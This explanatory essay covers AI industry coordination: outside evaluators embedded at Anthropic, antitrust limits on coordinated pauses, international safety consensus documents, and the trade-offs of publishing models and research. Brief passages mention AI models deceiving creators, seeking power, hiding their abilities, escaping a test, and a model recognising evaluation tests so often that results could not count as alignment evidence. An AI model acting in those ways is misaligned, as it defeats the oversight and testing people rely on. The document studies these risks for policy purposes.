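Other industries have tried self-regulation with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare INPO with Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemical industry that most observers consider less successful. They suggest that INPO may work better because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose serious sanctions. The accord, like Responsible Care, has no such regulator behind it. It could still improve safety at a company whose board had ignored it, but it does little to deter a company that wants to cut corners.

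### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out the first part of Amodei's plan within about a month. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

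Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for one narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR only, in October) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. So the evaluator focused on misuse has much less freedom than METR, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

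During the negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Reviewers may need those same secrets to judge how dangerous a model is. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who is too critical may not be invited back. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by requiring that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

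OpenAI's version was still a promise in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, although METR and Redwood had already run a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. If OpenAI keeps the promise, evaluators could help with the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But an evaluator has to publish enough for a rival to see that the company is keeping to a slower pace, and an assessment that covers only safeguards and incidents might not show this.

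The second step of Amodei's plan has advanced much less. In his November essay, he proposed it as legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing. Anthropic says it has begun to follow these principles voluntarily, and its delay to pretraining is the clearest example. No agreement yet requires its competitors to do the same.

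### Why antitrust law makes slowing down harder

Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. In the United States, the most relevant rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm they do. But courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without considering the companies' motives.

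Applied to AI companies, Felstead's analysis gives roughly the following results.

| What competitors might do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, report incidents to each other or build a model for safety research together | Probably lawful |
| Tell each other their planned prices or release dates | Risky, even without a formal agreement |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for safety research | Illegal, however good the cause |
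| Agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers | Illegal |
| Agree to pause development when a test finds a dangerous capability | Considerable risk of being illegal *per se* |

An agreement to pause is risky because it limits how much the companies produce. To customers, two companies that withhold better models for safety look much like two that withhold them to keep prices up.

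*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how AI developers might pause work together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and stop too. The developers investigate, add precautions and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on what commits the companies to it. If each decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If they sign a contract with each other, the risk is considerable. If each makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one fails an audit, a court might still see a joint restriction on output, although the companies would have a better defence if the auditor were independent and used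 objective tests. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's 2018 charter raises the same issue. It promises that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that an arrangement to help the other company might count as an agreement to restrict output.

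Felstead surveys several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which applies the rule of reason to joint research but excludes restrictions on output. A narrow exception could allow safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to do this.
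- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue over a particular plan. However, its answer wouldn't bind it later.

Only legislation would give companies much protection from antitrust liability. Official guidance can change with the administration, and it doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing. The White House Accord is not a law either, so it can't exempt companies that use their regular meetings to agree on a slowdown.

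It is unclear how much safety work antitrust law prevents. Felstead argues that companies avoid deeper collaboration because they fear a costly investigation, even where they would probably win in court. Anthropic did ask regulators for clearer guidance in 2024, but it and OpenAI tested each other's models the following year, after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for withholding information from competitors, and they can use antitrust law as an excuse.

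Companies may be able to slow down without an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which rivals merely watch and respond to each other, as a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium works this way, so it needs no contract. Whether companies can pace themselves legally may therefore depend on evaluators who publish what they see, although companies would need advice on how much they could reveal about unreleased products.

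### Whether coordination protects the leaders

Doctorow (2026) and Horowitz (2026), two critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. New safety rules may cost a large company very little but keep a small one out of the market. A limit on speed could also preserve the companies' ranking at the time it begins.

Karpf makes a similar complaint about Amodei. He agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but he doesn't think the leading company should choose the pace or that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei's own argument partly supports the critics, because he says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage",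 which could mean that the delay hurts their customers instead.

Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small companies. According to Lawfare, Amodei argues that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do this by applying certain provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that this spares them the burden. A large customer might, for example, require a small company to meet the same standards.

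A better reply is that the limit can be designed so that it doesn't preserve the leader's advantage. If every company may improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader stays in front for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule sets a maximum level of capability, which rises as safety research advances, the leader has to wait at the limit while others catch up. The pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh behave this way, and the leader loses its lead. Critics who fear a cartel should find the second design much less objectionable, and a leader's willingness to accept it would be a good test of its motives.

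The objection is stronger against private coordination than against law. A law can include exemptions, an appeals process and an end date, and voters can remove the people who wrote it. Six executives who meet regularly to set standards answer mainly to their shareholders. But critics of regulation can fairly reply that those executives may also help write the law.

### Which measures would reduce misuse

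Companies can help each other most directly by sharing information about threats. When one company bans a hacker, the others can look for the same methods and accounts. But the hacker from Zhuhai whom Unit 42 studied appears to have moved to DeepSeek, which doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, when American safeguards got in the way. A careful company makes accidents with its own systems less likely whatever its competitors do, but its refusals do little to prevent misuse if criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

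Cross-testing can find that weak point before criminals do, as Anthropic's results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggest. Cross-testing would be more useful if companies did it before release and repeated it after each fix. The accord's first layer requires monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but each company decides how to respond to the results.

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties for dangers that include hacking and biological weapons, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw unsafe models, The Decoder reported. These rules would bind companies that would never join a voluntary scheme, and would remove much of the advantage of releasing a model with weak safeguards. But an American agency could not withdraw weights that somebody had already downloaded, and it would have little power over a model that a Chinese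 company hosts in China.

Speed limits and embedded evaluators are meant mainly to prevent accidents. A slower pace would also give defenders more time to fix software before criminals get stronger tools, but only if developers of open models slow down too. Evaluators could also reduce misuse if they checked how well a company protects its model weights.

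## Cooperation between researchers and the limits of openness

Scientists in rival countries can cooperate without a treaty or contract, because they share their work mostly by publishing it. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met several times to discuss the dangers of AI and agree on research that could reduce them. But criminals and competitors read published research too, so scientists who want to cooperate have to decide what to withhold.

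### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for technical research on AI safety. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, the document that followed, divide this research into three areas:

- Risk assessment means measuring how likely an AI system is to do harm, and how severe the harm could be.
- Development means designing a system to behave as intended and checking that it does.
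- Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They spoke for themselves, so the document doesn't commit their employers to anything.

Song and colleagues also point out "areas of mutual interest", where a developer loses little by sharing results with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. The idea of areas of mutual interest comes from Bucknall and colleagues, so the Consensus shows that many experts accept their reasoning but does not test it.

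People from 13 countries attended a second meeting in May 2026. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new edition with a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that nobody manages to prevent. It had previously been a subheading of control. The priorities now include repairing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and making open-weight models safer, all of which mainly concern misuse. A companion report on AI agents deals more with accidents. Its recommendations include giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

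Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed to the 2026 edition. The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models feature in much of the evidence on misuse, and nobody from an American federal agency.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that treating AI as an adversarial race between great powers is not in the interest of any country's people. They say racing may harm everyone "if it involves cutting corners on risk management", but they don't show that it does. This is also the opinion of people who chose to attend a safety meeting. The opinion isn't confined to campaigners, since the steering committee includes both Max Tegmark, who represents the campaigning Future of Life Institute, and Chris Meserole, who represents the industry's Frontier Model Forum.

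### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a regular summary of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Because the panel gave only technical feedback and the report recommends no policies, a government could support it without agreeing to do anything.

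The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, as saying that the American government commented on drafts but "declined to sign the final version". He considered the refusal largely symbolic.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create, and so have limited incentives to help society prepare for them. Governments have a related problem, because a firm can move to a country with looser rules. The report's first edition, published in January 2025, warned more directly that competitive pressure may lead companies and governments to give risk management a lower priority. The report summarises existing research, so it lends authority to this argument but doesn't provide a new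 measurement of how much rivalry matters. It also lists drawbacks of international coordination, including slow negotiations and less freedom for countries to try out different rules.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A smaller group of senior scientists has made more specific demands. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) held meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, according to its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Participants in Shanghai included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

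In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines, kinds of AI that nobody should build. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these include systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. All concern loss of control, a form of accident.

The Venice meeting turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for emergency preparedness, a "safety assurance framework" and independent research into verification. Under the framework, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross the red lines, so regulators wouldn't have to prove the systems dangerous. Noema adds that countries could refuse market access to developers that don't comply. A careless company would then lose customers too, as under the European rule on lead-free solder.

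### Whether the experts changed anything

There is little evidence that these efforts changed what governments or companies do. At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo named updating the Consensus and developing better testing tools as priorities for the following 12 months. The update appeared, but Singapore had organised the project itself.

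China published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says that safeguards should keep AI from "getting out of control", which is also the scientists' main concern. Chinese participants in the dialogues may have influenced this wording, but the article doesn't mention a link. Amodei's proposed speed limits on recursive self-improvement also resemble one of the Beijing red lines, but he could easily have reached the idea independently.

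Governments and experts also have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 consultation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, sharing more research would help less than its supporters hope, because a company that skips a known precaution to save time will probably skip a newly published one too.

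Informal contact may have effects that don't appear in any document. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said he expected no treaties from that February's AI summit in India but thought such events helped countries coordinate informally. This is plausible but hard to test. The 2026 Singapore Consensus and the 2026 International AI Safety Report aren't independent, because Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin had senior roles in both.

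### What a developer can be open about

All these scientists favour sharing safety research, but "open cooperation" can also mean publishing the AI itself. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others, and he judged several kinds of openness separately.

| What the developer reveals | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
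|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | More people can use and improve AI | Rivals catch up | Good in the near term, risky late in a race |
| Safety techniques | Every developer can use them | They may reveal other secrets | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the developer | Little | Generally good |

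Bostrom also mentions openness about data but gives it no separate verdict.

His main worry about sharing science and source code is that it would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a leader with close rivals may be unable to stop and work on safety. It may also be unable to use a safe version of its AI if that version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. When many developers are near the front, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

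Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, but it may not spread power evenly. If computing power is the scarce resource, the governments and companies that can afford it will benefit most. If only one insight is missing, a small team that finds it could combine it with published research and win.

Bostrom sees a further benefit if openness commits developers to sharing what they gain from AI. Developers who expect a share even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness would then reduce both the lead and the enmity. With the lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 used earlier, halving only the lead raises the risk of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. If openness also halves the enmity, the risk stays at 60 percent. Openness makes this race safer only if it reduces the enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

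In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication stops the race because no laboratory can get ahead. Bostrom is less optimistic because differences in computing power and data would remain. He also suggests that a project could start open and become closed later, since most early findings would spread anyway. But rivals can't rely on a promise of openness that a developer may withdraw. OpenAI, for example, first promised to share its work and later kept the weights of its strongest models private.

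Openness can also both reduce and increase the risk of accidents. Outsiders can find dangers that a developer's own staff overlook, especially because people deceive themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities. But if many developers build on the same code, they may all inherit the same flaw.

### The most careless actor

When OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, they said they wanted to make powerful AI available to everyone. Elon Musk argued that this was the best defence against misuse, because no small group would then have AI "superpower". Sam Altman expected many AIs in the hands of mostly good people to stop the occasional bad actor.

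The blogger Scott Alexander objected within days. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her discoveries before she has made them safe, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how fast everyone goes.

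This is mainly an argument about accidents. Alexander fears that nobody will control the first superintelligence, so he thinks that even a villain controlling it would be better than what he expects. Musk and Altman were more worried about misuse by whoever owned the only powerful AI. The two sides could therefore agree on how openness spreads AI and still disagree about whether to be open.

Alexander's argument against openness assumes that AI will jump from weak to superhuman very quickly and that such AI will be hard to control. He accepts that openness has some value if progress is slow and control is easy. Open-weight models have since improved alongside closed ones for several years without such a jump. This weakens the case against publishing today's models, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if developers automated AI research.

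Defenders of open weights can also point to benefits that Alexander mostly ignored. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that open-weight models distribute power, reduce dependence on a few providers and make it easier for outside researchers to study safety. They warn that keeping some models closed could seriously hinder science. In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness" essential for India and other developing countries, which have few frontier developers of their own.

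Another reply is that publishing a model matters little if criminals can already get one as good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that some companies judge new models by the risk they add to what is already available, or "marginal risk". The reasoning is sound for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten developers could all pass the test by each publishing a model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

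Altman's hope that good users will stop bad ones depends on how easy it is to defend against an attack. Bostrom gives the example of a harmful organism that is cheap to make but prohibitively expensive to protect against. Giving more people the tools to make it would increase the danger even if almost all of those people were good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Altman's argument works better for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it.

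### Five things a laboratory could publish

Suppose an AI laboratory is deciding whether to publish each item below. The effects listed are judgements based on the arguments and evidence so far, not measurements.

| Item | Who gains | Misuse | Accidents | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes weapons instructions from training data | All developers and the public | Less | Little change | Little change |
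| Method for testing whether a model hides its abilities | Developers and regulators | Slightly less | Fewer | Little change |
| Report on an agent that escaped from a test | Other developers and possible victims | More, if it reveals an unfixed flaw | Fewer | Little change |
| Data on how to make a virus more dangerous | A few specialists, and attackers | More | Possibly more, if untrained people try the work | Little change |
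| Weights of a frontier model | Researchers, businesses, rivals and attackers | More | Could go either way | Closer |

The easiest decision is whether to share filters that remove bioweapon instructions from training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe such filters as an area of mutual interest, because no developer benefits from having those instructions in its data. A rival that uses a shared filter becomes safer without gaining a competitive advantage.

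The laboratory should publish how its test works but keep the questions secret. Song and colleagues want evaluation materials kept secure so that developers can't prepare their models for them. Models can also undermine a test by recognising it. When Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model said it recognised the tests so often that Apollo couldn't treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. If the questions were posted online and ended up in training data, later models might recognise them even more easily.

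Incident reports are useful to everyone, but one that explains exactly how an agent broke into a widely used program could help criminals until the program's developer fixes the flaw. The laboratory could immediately warn the people affected and publish the details later.

The case for publication is weakest for the virus data. Publishing it would hardly affect the race, which shows that a publication can be dangerous without giving a competitor a commercial advantage. Vaccine researchers may need the data, but they can get it without the laboratory publishing it.

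Model weights are the hardest case for openness because releasing them brings the largest benefits as well as serious dangers. A laboratory can correct a mistaken report or replace a weak filter, but it can't take back weights it has released.

Publishing two items can also be worse than publishing either alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and others, who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to later training on that material as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This is a promising way to make open weights safer. But if somebody publishes a well-organised dataset of the missing material, an attacker can train the open model on it without having to collect it first.

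### When safety research also improves capabilities

Decisions about sharing safety knowledge should be separate from decisions about sharing capabilities. Teaching a rival how to prevent an accident makes everyone safer, but teaching it how to build a stronger model gives the leader in the race less time to be careful. Bostrom adds that researchers already share much of their safety work, so a general policy of openness would speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

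Some findings belong to both categories. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that companies hesitate to use AI agents because they don't trust them to be reliable and secure. Research that makes agents more reliable prevents accidents, but it also removes an obstacle to selling them, so developers could earn more by building the next generation first. Similarly, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training data can show which data taught a model to deceive people, but they may also show which data would make it better at programming.

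Defensive tools can also help attackers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws and reportedly helped stop an attack in 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws to exploit. Publication can therefore create a risk of misuse even if it gives no AI company a lead.

A laboratory can test a finding by asking how much a developer with no interest in safety would pay for it. Such a developer would pay nothing for a filter that removes weapons instructions, but a great deal for a method that lets agents work reliably for a week. This test helps identify findings that could intensify a race, but it wouldn't identify the virus data as dangerous, so the laboratory also needs to ask what a criminal would pay.

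### Between open and closed

A developer can release a model in stages, watching for problems before it gives more people access. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. But two computer scientists published their own replica of the largest version more than two months before OpenAI finished. Staged release gives a developer time to find problems only while nobody else can or will publish an equivalent model.

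Developers can also limit access to vetted researchers. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, but the weights leaked. It is safer to let researchers run their tests on computers that the developer controls. Song and colleagues recommend secure facilities where outsiders can test a model thoroughly but cannot steal it. Bostrom also favours partial openness of this kind, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Such access provides much of the safety benefit of publication and gives little help to rivals and criminals, but researchers need the developer's permission.

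A laboratory could also publish a model's weights after removing dangerous knowledge. Filtering the training data seems to work best, although researchers don't yet know which capabilities it can remove. Removing knowledge from a finished model is less reliable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that the best methods resist only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. A developer should therefore test its model by trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before publishing the weights, which they say few developers do.

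Someone also has to decide which researchers to trust, and politics can interfere with that decision. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars in 2026 because of American sanctions, and barred them from reviewing. Several Chinese scientific organisations then shunned the conference, and 16 Chinese societies launched their own initiative on AI governance. A government may have good reason to keep a military laboratory away from a powerful model. But if it excludes Chinese scientists in general, it also excludes the people best placed to persuade Chinese developers to adopt the same safeguards.
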